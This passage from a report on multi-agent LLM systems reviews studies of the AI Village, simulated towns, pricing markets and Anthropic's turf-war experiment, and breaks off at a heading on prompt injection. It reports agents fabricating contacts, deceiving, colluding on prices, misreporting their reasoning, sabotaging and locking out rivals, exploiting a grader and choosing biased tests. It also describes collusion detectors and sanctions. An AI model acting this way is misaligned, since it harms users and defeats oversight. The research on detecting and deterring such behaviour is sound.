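Agents' errors offset one another only if they differ. As with the crowding formula in the previous section, if any two of N estimates have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of N/[1 + (N − 1)r] independent estimates. If r is 0.1, 45 agents are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small pilot how many of a team's agents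 contribute independent evidence, which a firm can use before paying for more agents.

### The AI Village

Most of these trials last minutes or hours, but the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, has run since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and the agents share a group chat. The organisers set a new goal every few weeks, such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise.

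The shared chat helped agents most in a contest to play computer games. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without the chat, agents stayed with whichever game they had tried first.

False claims spread through the chat just as easily. While the agents were planning an event, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts, the other agents treated it as real, and the group lost more than eight hours. In a few separate trials, the organisers gave one of the Village's goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. The Village had 11 agents by the end of 2025, so if that result holds, most of the money spent on running them achieved very little. Tekofsky warns,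 however, that the Village shows what can happen without measuring how often it does.

The Village has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes agents that praised and enlarged one another's ideas. Within five minutes, they had turned a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. In a game with secret saboteurs, one agent accidentally confessed in the chat and then denied it. Another produced the timestamped logs, but the group came to doubt its own records, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised. This is the same as the split-facts failure, except that the decisive evidence was in plain view.

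The agents' 2026 charity campaign raised $510, compared with about $2,000 a year earlier. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the fall mainly to a smaller human audience. People could no longer join the chat, and those following along had been the main donors. The totals are therefore weak evidence of whether the agents got better or worse. But the agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, and there is little sign that their output brought in donations. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

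### Conditions that favour a gain

A project at Google DeepMind had much of what the Village lacked. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of agents searched for quantum computer programs that use fewer resources. The teams could divide the work because parts of a program can be improved separately. Each team had to prove that its program was correct and state the resources it needed, and software outside the agents' control checked the proof against a fixed specification. This check allowed one team to build on another's result without having to trust that team.

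Teams of agents shared their results through a wiki and discussed unproven ideas at scheduled conferences. Across three scientific problems, 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 15% from other teams' wiki entries and 24% from conferences. The share from other teams varied from 13% on one problem to 63% on another. One team proposed the largest single improvement to one program, a 34% cut in its cost, and a second team refined and proved it. The researchers did not run the same teams in isolation, so some teams might have reached the same ideas alone.

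The checker has to be sound, because any error it misses spreads to other agents through the shared record. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that 100 mathematics agents properly solved 37 of 71 problems before one found a flaw in the automatic grader. False proofs then spread through their shared library. DeepMind's quantum teams also found loopholes, including one in how the specification counted certain operations, and people had to rewrite the specification.

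The case for specialisation is weaker. Agents in the vulnerability search specialised without being told to and did well, and the final program for one of DeepMind's problems combined techniques from three teams. But assigning roles to the game builders helped little, and splitting up the Minecraft task made performance worse. Specialisation seems to help when it follows real divisions in the work.

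A record helps only if other agents use it. In DeepMind's project, a note proving that one shortcut could not work led two other teams to drop similar proposals, and new teams could start from the best solution in the wiki. The Village's agents write onboarding guides but do not point newcomers to them. They also keep relearning the same lessons, even though they can search the project's history. A designer can make reuse more likely by showing each agent the best verified result when it starts work.

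## Mixed populations, drift over weeks, and testing before opening

Most groups in the experiments above ran on a single model and finished within hours. A firm's environment may contain models from several companies and run for months, so its designer needs to know whether agents behave differently alongside other models and whether their behaviour changes over weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) investigated both questions in *Emergence World* by running five copies of a simulated town for 15 days.

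### Five towns with the same rules

Each town had ten agents, more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents' names, jobs, rules and starting resources were the same in every town.

Agents lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. To earn credits, agents pitched their recent work to one another and voted on who deserved a grant. Any agent could also propose a law, which passed if 70% of all agents supported it.

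The agents had tools for punching, stealing and arson. These acts were crimes under the instructions, but the software let agents commit them and did nothing when another agent filed a complaint. The instructions also listed punching as a way to gain influence, and Anchor, the town's official conflict mediator, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". The towns therefore tested how models handle contradictory instructions as well as whether they obey the law.

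Akkil and colleagues report how many agents survived and how many articles they added to the town's constitution. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and most of the voting figures come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
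| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 | None cast | 0 |

Akkil and colleagues report lower approval in the mixed town, around 55%. The Claude town had no crimes, but a separate audit found the most confirmed cases of deception there.

The Grok agents all died within four days. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) reconstructed the town from the released logs and concluded that the agents appear to have run out of energy rather than killed one another. Some died with enough credits to pay for a recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents, which died within a week, also failed to look after themselves, while the Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all survived. The crime figures therefore explain little about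 which towns collapsed.

### Agreement or rubber-stamping

The Claude agents cast 332 votes, and 98% were in favour, even though they had instructions not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues treat an approval rate above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping.

The voting rule exaggerates agreement a little, but not enough to explain 98% approval. A proposer counted as one vote in favour, so a proposal passed as soon as six others supported it, and opponents who hadn't yet voted were never counted. Suppose that one of the nine other agents had opposed every proposal and that all nine voted in random order. The opponent would have voted before the sixth supporter two-thirds of the time, giving an average of 0.67 votes against for every six in favour, or 90% approval. There were only about seven votes against in the whole run.

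The agents did agree, then, but they may not have thought about what they were agreeing to. Some of the debate might have happened before the vote, because agents could comment on a proposal and its author could revise it, but Akkil and colleagues do not report how often this changed a proposal. On the first day the agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity, which doesn't suggest long deliberation. Ten copies of one model are also likely to share opinions, so their near-unanimous vote is not much better evidence that a law is wise than one copy's opinion would be.

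A direct test would be to submit a bad proposal, such as one that contradicts a law from the day before or gives all the town's credits to its author. If the agents rejected it, that would be evidence that their usual approval depends on what a proposal says.

### The mixed town

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents. (Their table lists thefts and arson separately from the column headed "Viol.", so a reader has to add all three to get these totals.)

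These counts are uncertain. Emergence AI's announcement reports 352 crimes for the same town, and an appendix to the paper attributes 56 arsons to Flora, exactly twice the number in the table. But even if other agents committed all 115 extra crimes, Flora and Mira would still be responsible for 61% of the total.

Akkil and colleagues also compared how often each model broke the rules in the two settings, as a share of all its actions.

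| Model | Alone | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, which they call normative drift. On this reading, better-behaved neighbours restrained the Grok agents, and worse-behaved ones made a Claude agent behave worse. But they describe the town as having a "low-violation majority" when they explain Grok's improvement and a "high-violation majority" when they discuss the Claude agents. The theory is hard to prove wrong if the same neighbours can be described either way.

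The agents' jobs could also explain Grok's improvement. In the mixed town, Grok ran the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist, while Gemini ran Anchor. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a newer Grok model for every agent in their rebuilt town, and Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in another. If Anchor committed a similar share in the original Grok town and took a tenth of all actions, the other nine agents would have had a violation rate of only 0.5% to 0.7%, and most of Grok's improvement would come from giving Anchor's job to another model.

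Anchor was probably not that dominant in the original. Five agents committed violations there on the first day, and one of them, Kade, whose job was to take risks, had a rate of 3.6% over the run. So the jobs may explain only part of the difference. Anyone with the released logs could check by comparing the same three Grok agents in both towns, though they would have to allow for the Grok town lasting four days and the mixed town fifteen.

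Claude's change comes from a single episode. On day 10, after Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library, Kade, which Claude ran in this town, threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. This may have been retaliation, though Akkil and colleagues present it as an agent adopting its neighbours' norms. Kade targeted only Flora, which fits retaliation better than a general loss of scruples. Nobody in the Claude town ever burned Kade's home, so Kade may have been just as ready to retaliate there but never had a reason to. Either way, tests with only Claude agents would have missed this behaviour, which supports the researchers' advice to test models in the kind of population they will join.

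Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but Emergence AI mentions a simpler cause: seven of them had died. One was Mira, who had committed 102 of the violations. According to ThePrint, the other agents had drafted an "agent removal act" and voted Mira out, and Mira also voted for the removal.

The biggest problem is that these figures describe only one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the general pattern consistent, but they do not give the other runs' numbers, and they warn against drawing causal conclusions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues show how misleading a single run can be. Their five runs under one set of rules produced 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. They tested no mixed populations, so their work does not confirm or refute normative drift. Normative drift is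 plausible, but the mixed town is only anecdotal evidence for it, because the town had just two or three agents per model and every agent ran on a cheaper model rather than its maker's best.

### A research programme in the mixed town

The mixed town also produced some impressive work. On day 12, the other Claude agent, Lovely, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 actions in the town. Lovely estimated how aggression related to scientific output and made four predictions, with probabilities, to be scored later. The analysis built on four earlier papers by the town's agents, including one by Kade. Akkil and colleagues describe this as a self-organised research programme by two agents. Lovely also placed 47 bricks to build a monument to agents that had died.

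This is a good example of useful behaviour that a short test with a fixed task would not have revealed. It was less spontaneous than it sounds, though, because every agent's instructions called science the "richest calling" in the town, Kade's job included publishing the results of public bets, and Lovely's was to preserve the town's history. Akkil and colleagues did not rely on the findings of the analysis, which covered only five agents, and do not report whether its predictions came true.

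The agents' other achievements were modest. They could write new tools and share them with everyone, but across all five towns they added only two and used them nine times in total.

### How agents drift

Drift is gradual change in agents' behaviour over a long run. The clearest sign of a change over time comes from the Claude town, where an automated classifier flagged nothing for the first nine days and then flagged 29 actions, all for deception. A one-week trial would have missed all of them. Differences between the towns do not show drift by themselves, because the Grok agents were fighting within hours.

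In the Gemini town, the classifier flagged about 36 actions a day in the first week and 77 a day after that. These figures may overstate the increase, because the classifier also counted agents' notes about crimes, and those notes accumulate over time.

Memory is one likely cause of drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort what an agent knows. For example, the purchasing firm's Records agent might note that the firm prefers recycled paper when prices are similar. After a few rounds of summarising, the note might become "the firm buys only recycled paper". An agent can also learn a clumsy workaround and keep using it, or move away from its original goal as biases build up in its memory.

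The same paper proposes measuring drift by converting an agent's memory and a trusted record into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculating the distance between them. This could catch memories that differ greatly from the facts. But changing "prefers" to "buys only" in a memory might barely change the embedding while affecting every order the agent places, so a designer should also check the agents' actions.

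Accurate memories can also cause trouble when agents apply them to unrelated tasks. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this with 105 scenarios in which an agent remembered a preference that had no bearing on its current task. For example, an agent that remembers its user is careful with money might choose the slowest delivery for an urgent part. The eight models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with irrelevant preferences. Telling agents to ignore such memories or filtering them by relevance did not fully solve the problem.

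It is still unclear how much real systems will drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success and a threefold rise in the need for human help, but these figures come from a simulation rather than working systems.

A designer can test for drift by giving agents the same task on the first day and again after a month. If they do worse, the designer can repeat the task with the month's memories removed. If they then recover, the memories are the likely cause. If not, something else has probably changed, such as the model or the other agents' behaviour.

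### How many runs, and with which models

An environment that worked once in testing may easily fail the next time. If a serious failure happens in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, five clean runs therefore cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 45%. Twenty clean runs lower that limit to 14%, and 59 lower it to 5%.

Few firms can afford 59 month-long trials. Hyland-Wood and colleagues saved time by making energy fall five times faster and running their town for two or three simulated days. This works for testing whether agents remember to recharge, but it could miss drift because the agents' memories don't grow any faster. Firms could look for drift more cheaply by running one long trial, saving the agents' memories and starting many short trials from them.

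The models should also change jobs between runs. In the mixed town, nobody could tell whether Grok's agents behaved well because of their neighbours or because Gemini had Anchor's job. Four runs are enough to try all four models in all ten jobs, if each job passes to the next model on the list after each run. The designer would then repeat the four runs to see how much results vary by chance. To isolate the effect of neighbours, the designer can keep one agent's model and job fixed and change only the agents around it.

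### Planted faults and several measures

Testers can cause problems deliberately, which is faster than waiting for them to happen. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a testbed for this, in which agents communicate through shared boards and work towards a joint goal, such as scheduling meetings that suit everyone. Software scores the result from 0 for the worst possible schedule to 100 for the best. Testers can repeat a set-up with the same random starting conditions, then add a malicious agent, alter messages or flood the agents with text to see what difference each makes.

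Ten agents running GPT-4.1-mini scored 81.8 on scheduling. A malicious agent lowered the score by 0.1 and three rounds of altered messages lowered it by 2.7, both well within the normal variation between runs. These scores don't support the claim by Nakamura and colleagues, who reported them, that one malicious agent is enough to misalign the whole system.

The system did much worse on other measures. When an agent asked another for a third party's private information, it got the information with 100% accuracy, even though the other agent had instructions to keep it secret. Flooding the agents with text crashed the system in all 30 attempts. A firm that checked only the quality of the schedules would have approved the environment without finding either problem.

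A good average can also hide failed runs. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, often failed to make all its decisions, and Nakamura and colleagues left those runs out. It scored 77.4 on a home-energy task, while the much larger GPT-4.1 scored 66.2. Some of that lead may come from excluding its failed runs.

*Colosseum* (2026) uses Terrarium to look for collusion. A language model rates the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5, while other measures track what the agents do. Each can catch what the other misses, since agents can discuss a plan they never carry out, or coordinate without discussing it, as Anthropic's pricing agents did through their listings.

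The purchasing firm could plant faults such as a false price cut, a duplicate invoice and a supplier that floods Reader with email. It could then count wrong orders and leaked contract terms, and measure how long the agents take to notice each problem.

### Early-warning signs

Akkil and colleagues believe that the first week was enough to show where each town was heading. If so, an operator could step in before much damage was done. But the researchers looked for the signs after they knew how the towns had ended, and two of the five had already died out by the end of that week. Emergence AI's announcement, by contrast, suggests that towns can collapse too suddenly for anyone to intervene.

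Testers could find out who is right by picking a warning sign from half of their runs and checking whether it predicts the outcome of the rest. Possible signs from the towns include agents that stop doing routine upkeep, a few agents committing most of the violations, and chains of retaliation. None of these would have warned anyone about the deception in the Claude town, which began after the first week. Operators can pause when they see an early sign of trouble, but a quiet first week doesn't prove that the environment is safe.

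### Staged admission

Even thorough testing misses things that happen only with real users and outside agents, so it makes sense to open an environment gradually. The purchasing firm could start with recorded emails, simulated suppliers and no real money. Next, it could let Reader open real email while a person approves every order. Buyer could then place small orders with two or three familiar suppliers before the firm admits more suppliers and raises the spending limit.

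The firm should decide in advance what would make it stop or go back a stage. Each stage needs to last long enough for the agents' memories to fill up and for the harness to summarise them several times. The firm should save copies of those memories along the way so that it can restore an earlier version if the agents start to drift.

Replacing a model should send the environment back to the first stage, because the new model may react differently to the same neighbours. The firm can enforce this for its own three agents. But a supplier can change the model behind its agent without telling anyone, so the firm also needs to repeat some of the planted faults after the environment opens.

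## Written rules, enforced rules and the settling of conflicts

When tests reveal unwanted behaviour, a firm can tell its agents not to do it, have the software block it, or penalise it afterwards. Simulated markets give the best evidence on which of these methods works. None of the three is enough when two agents have incompatible instructions, because each may be doing what its user asked.

### Three kinds of rule

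A designer can use written rules in the agents' instructions, gates in the software, and sanctions, which are penalties the environment imposes after it detects a breach. The purchasing firm might use all three, and each can fail in a different way.

| Rule | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Buyer has instructions to compare three suppliers before ordering | Buyer ignores or misreads them |
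| Gate | The payment software rejects orders above £500 unless a person approves | Buyer splits a £900 order in two |
| Sanction | A supplier whose agent misstates a price loses access for a month | Nobody notices, or the sale is worth more than a month's access |

The idea of giving agents laws is much older than language models. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a building full of robots with different programmers. If every robot keeps to the right, no two meet head-on, and they don't need a central controller or a negotiation each time they pass. Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out two laws for robots on a grid. The simpler law has every robot follow the same fixed path through every square. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to go round the whole grid to reach the square next door. The other law sets up one-way streets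 and gives each junction to whichever robot arrives first. Routes are much shorter, but the robots must be able to sense their neighbours.

Both laws work only if every programmer obeys them. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged in *Stable social laws* that the theory had assumed obedience, and that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer.

Electronic institutions make agents act through software that applies the rules. *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, describes "governors", programs that pass on an agent's action only if the rules permit it. Researchers in this field call preventing breaches this way "regimentation", and use "enforcement" to mean detecting a breach and responding to it. Some systems use gates to control access and sanctions for rules that software can't check in advance or that an agent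 may have a good reason to break.

The software cannot detect some breaches. In a simulated market for water rights, Criado and colleagues consider an owner who sells a right without registering the sale. The software still lists the seller as the owner, so no gate will stop the seller from acting as the owner. They therefore add a grievance procedure that lets other users report a breach.

Gates also can't guarantee results in the physical world. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that software can block a forbidden command but can't ensure that a building never enters a forbidden state. The purchasing firm can block an order that exceeds its budget, but no gate can guarantee that the office never runs out of paper.

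Designers of language-model agents often rely on written rules rather than enforced ones. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares an agent's standing instructions to social laws that the agent has to interpret for itself. In Emergence World, for instance, the written rules prohibited arson, but no check stopped agents from using the arson tool. Sanctions are not necessarily better, because a fine can influence an agent only if it sets back one of the agent's goals and the harness shows the agent the loss.

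### Sellers that keep prices high

Pricing is a hard test for a rule against collusion, because an agent told to maximise profit has a reason to break it. In the first round of Anthropic's pricing game, where all the agents paid the same wholesale price, one agent with a private channel wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

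Closing the channel didn't stop the agents from matching prices, because each could still see the others' public listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion but doesn't give the prices they settled on. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also end up with the same price if they undercut one another down to cost.

Profits are better evidence. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a market for 200 rounds. They could not communicate, but they could see one another's last 20 prices. Lee measured how far average profit rose from the competitive level (0%) towards what a monopolist would earn (100%). Groups running a small Claude model reached 79%, those running a small Gemini model 72%, and DeepSeek groups 24%. GPT groups gained nothing, but only because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers.

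High profits don't prove that sellers are sustaining a cartel. In economic theory, a cartel lasts because its members punish anyone who cheats. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and comparing the rival's next moves in the two versions. Of nine models without special training for the game, only one punished the cut. Some of the others seemed to follow crude rules of thumb, since their prices changed relative to the competitive level when the researchers multiplied the currency by ten. If prices are high because a model misunderstands the market, giving the firm a better model may be more useful than sanctioning it.

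Reading agents' reasoning doesn't reliably show whether they are colluding. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared what nine models wrote with how they set prices. The most collusive model wrote openly that it aimed to cooperate but gave a misleading account of how it chose its prices. The model with the most accurate account still charged more than the competitive price.

A designer can also limit what sellers see. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two DeepSeek agents charged 22% more than the competitive price when both could see past prices, and 7% more when one of them couldn't see its rival's. The effect was proportionally weaker with GPT-5-mini, where the markup fell from 57% to 42%. The purchasing firm could hide each supplier's offer from the others until the noon deadline.

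### When a fine is large enough

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs 10 per unit to make, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each chooses the output that maximises its own profit given what the other produces, both make 30 units. The price is then 40, and each seller earns a profit of 30 × (40 − 10) = 900 a round.

If they collude, they cut their combined output to 45 units, or 22.5 each. The price rises to 55, and each seller earns 22.5 × 45 = 1,012.50 a round, which is 112.50 more than without collusion.

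A fine deters collusion only if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is greater than that gain:

chance of detection × fine > 112.50.

The fine has to exceed 450 if the environment detects collusion in a quarter of rounds, and 225 if it detects collusion in half of them.

This assumes that the environment never fines honest sellers. If it also fines them by mistake in 10% of rounds, honesty becomes less attractive. Only the difference between the two rates, 15 percentage points, then discourages collusion, and the fine has to exceed 750. A more sensitive detector may catch more cartels but weaken the deterrent by fining more honest sellers.

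Colluding sellers also have a reason to cheat each other. If one keeps its output at 22.5 units, the other can earn about 1,139 by making 33.75. If the victim then returns to competing, the cheat earns 112.50 less in each later round than it would have by colluding. After two such rounds, the cheat has lost more than it gained, so sellers that expect a long relationship may not need a formal agreement to keep colluding.

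### A ban and a system of fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with sanctions in a similar market. Two agents ran firms and chose how much of each of two products to make. They couldn't message each other, but they saw past prices, outputs and profits and kept notes between rounds. In earlier research, agents in this kind of market had learned to collude by taking one product each.

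There were 90 runs with no rule against collusion, 90 with a written ban and 90 with sanctions. Each set covered three pairs of agents running the same model and three pairs running different models. The written ban prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned the agents that someone might be monitoring them.

The system of sanctions had four main parts:

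- **A public rule graph.** This file listed each status a firm could have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the permitted moves between them. It also set the fines, which rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
- **A detector.** An ordinary program, with no language model, looked for four signs of collusion. These were simultaneous changes in output, outputs that stayed unusually close together for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
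- **A controller.** When the detector flagged a firm, the controller checked that the rule graph permitted the penalty and then applied it.
- **A log.** This recorded the evidence and every action in a form that makes later tampering detectable.

Each round, the agents received a notice of both firms' status, any penalties and how to regain good standing. A firm could do this by behaving well for several rounds.

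| | No rule | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban reduced severe collusion by only five runs out of 90, which could easily be chance. Its effect also varied by model. Grok-4 Fast's average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the average score for all six pairings.

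The threat of a fine was rarely enough to prevent every breach. In 81 of the 90 runs with sanctions, the controller took action at least once, and it imposed 427 fines across those runs. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 other suspensions because the suspected coordination hadn't lasted long enough. The agents seem to have changed their behaviour largely in response to warnings and fines they received during the run.

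### Measuring what the detector misses

The detector and the collusion score use some of the same signals. Both measure how far one firm dominates each product and how far each firm concentrates on one product. They measure dominance with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, with each share written as a decimal. The index is 0.5 when two firms each have half the market and 1 for a monopoly. The notices also advised firms to diversify across products, which directly improves the collusion score.

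The experiment therefore shows that sanctions stopped agents from dividing up the products, but it's less clear that customers benefited. In the worked example, each seller has half the market whether they compete at 30 units each or collude at 22.5, so the index is 0.5 either way and can't detect the cartel. Checking whether their outputs stay close wouldn't help either, because they are equal in both cases.

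The profit figures are another reason for caution. Severe collusion fell by almost 90%, but total profit fell by only 16%, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute some of the fall in profit to the fines themselves. They also acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. A better test would include the prices customers paid and the total amount produced, neither of which the detector used.

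It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the firms with sanctions received regular advice on how to comply as well. Another 90 runs with the advice but no penalties would have separated the two effects.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a written warning about monitoring and a hidden penalty for overcharging on two DeepSeek agents that set prices as sellers. Under the penalty, the agents saw lower profits after overcharging but received no explanation. On a price scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is the monopoly price, the sellers averaged 0.57 with no regulator, 0.24 with the warning and 0.08 with the penalty. Lower profits alone can evidently change an agent's behaviour, but the warning reduced prices about two-thirds as much as the penalty did. These averages come from only seven runs each, and Garra's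 penalty used the exact competitive price, which a regulator of a real market would have to estimate.

Written bans can also push prices too low. When Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5-mini sellers not to collude, their prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a ban made the same model collude more. The two studies used different markets and wording, and Keppo and colleagues ran each version only five times, but the contrast suggests that a firm should test a written rule with its own model and market. It should also check for overcorrection, since a pricing agent that sells at cost makes no profit.

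### More than two sellers

Neither Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues nor Garra tested sanctions on more than two language-model sellers. In the worked example, adding sellers changes how large a fine needs to be.

| Sellers | Profit each if they compete | Profit each if they collude | Gain from colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 1,012.50 | 112.50 |
| 3 | 506.25 | 675 | 168.75 |
| 5 | 225 | 405 | 180 |

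A fine of 35% of profit would deter two sellers from colluding if the environment detected collusion in at least 32% of rounds. It couldn't deter five sellers even if the environment always detected collusion, because each would gain 180 and pay less than 142. A designer who copied the experiment's lowest rate into a larger market would need to rely on the experiment's minimum fine or higher rates to deter collusion.

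The detector's thresholds would need to change too. In the experiment, penalties could ease only if the concentration index was 0.65 or lower. If one of five sellers made 75% of the sales and the other four split the rest equally, the index would be only 0.58.

On the other hand, larger groups may find it harder to collude. In the tests by Keppo and colleagues, DeepSeek sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price in pairs, 36% more in threes, 11% more in fours and 3% more in fives. One explanation is that a seller in a larger group gains more by cheating. But Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers earned most of the monopoly gain in groups of four, so a designer can't rely on group size alone to prevent collusion.

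It can also be hard to decide whom to fine. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini sellers started with the highest prices, while the Claude and DeepSeek sellers priced slightly below them and earned more. A fine on whoever raised prices first would have fallen only on the Gemini sellers, even though they benefited least of the three.

### Three agents, one program

Fines don't help if the agents' users want incompatible things. That was the problem in the "turf war" experiment mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic's three agents had to rewrite one program in three different languages. Each agent had its own machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine they could all reach. Each run lasted four hours.

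The agents mistook one another for saboteurs and retaliated, escalating to disguised interference and lockouts. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and sorted the endings into four groups: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, although in some Mythos runs one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. A more capable agent can force its rivals out sooner, so runs that end in a truce may still involve harm.

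In many of the successful truces, the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions rather than hostile rivals. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene. These truces are much better than endless sabotage, but they came after the agents had already done damage.

Some truces also ignored what the users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions, which would have left two of the three users with nothing. None of the three had agreed to the contest.

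All the agents were Claude models, and each run used three copies of the same one. Copies may reach agreement more easily because they reason alike, so the 98% figure may not hold among agents from different companies.

### Owners, locks, arbiters and people

In Anthropic's experiment, the program had no owner and there was no agreed way to settle disputes. A designer could add several safeguards, but the experiment doesn't show how well any of them would work.

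Ownership means that one agent or user controls each file or decision, and others can only propose changes. It needs a gate that blocks direct changes by non-owners, since the agents in the turf war could have ignored a written list of owners. With a gate, two of those three agents would have found at their first attempted change that they lacked permission. Ownership fails if agents have administrator rights that let them remove the gate. It may also lead agents to stop collaborating, much as some of the game builders merged their work by staying out of one another's files.

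A lock lets only one agent at a time change something. The environment can give the lock to whichever agent asks first, as with the junctions in Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid. Locks stop one agent from overwriting a file while another is editing it, but they wouldn't have ended the turf war. Each agent could have waited its turn, rewritten the program in its own language and passed the lock to the next.

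Locks can also leave a group stuck, as with the philosophers who each hold one fork and wait for another. A standard remedy is to number the locks and make every agent take the lower-numbered one first. The philosopher between forks 1 and 5 then has to start with fork 1, so the five can't all end up holding one fork each. Locks should also expire, in case an agent crashes while holding one.

An arbiter hears both sides and decides. It can be a program, a person or another agent, like the one that ruled on the flaws found in Anthropic's vulnerability search. In the turf war, an arbiter could have chosen a language by testing the three versions, but the users would have needed to agree on the tests beforehand so that no agent could pick tests that favoured its own version. An arbiter running the same model as the agents may share their mistakes. Its decision also needs a gate to enforce it,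 or the losing agent can ignore it.

Only people can settle some conflicts, because agents can't know which of their users should give way. When agents discover incompatible instructions, the environment could stop all changes, keep the last working version running and show the conflicting instructions to everyone who gave them. But work has to wait for an answer, and people who receive too many requests may start approving them without much thought. Shoham and Tennenholtz made a similar point about central arbiters, and wanted laws that would prevent most disputes. Agents should also post their tasks before they start, so that others can spot a clash before anyone does damage.

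Suppose the purchasing firm's finance manager tells Records to keep paper spending under £200 a month, while the office manager tells Buyer to keep three months' supply in stock. If both agents can place and cancel orders, Buyer may keep ordering paper and Records may keep cancelling it. The firm can avoid this by letting only Buyer change orders, locking the budget while an order is in progress, and having Records send any objection to both managers. The order then waits until they agree.

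## Private data, untrusted text and outside action in one agent

The finance manager and the office manager are both allowed to instruct the purchasing firm's agents. Suppliers aren't, but the agents read suppliers' emails, which can contain instructions. An agent that follows those instructions could reveal the firm's contracts or order goods nobody wanted.

### How prompt injection works

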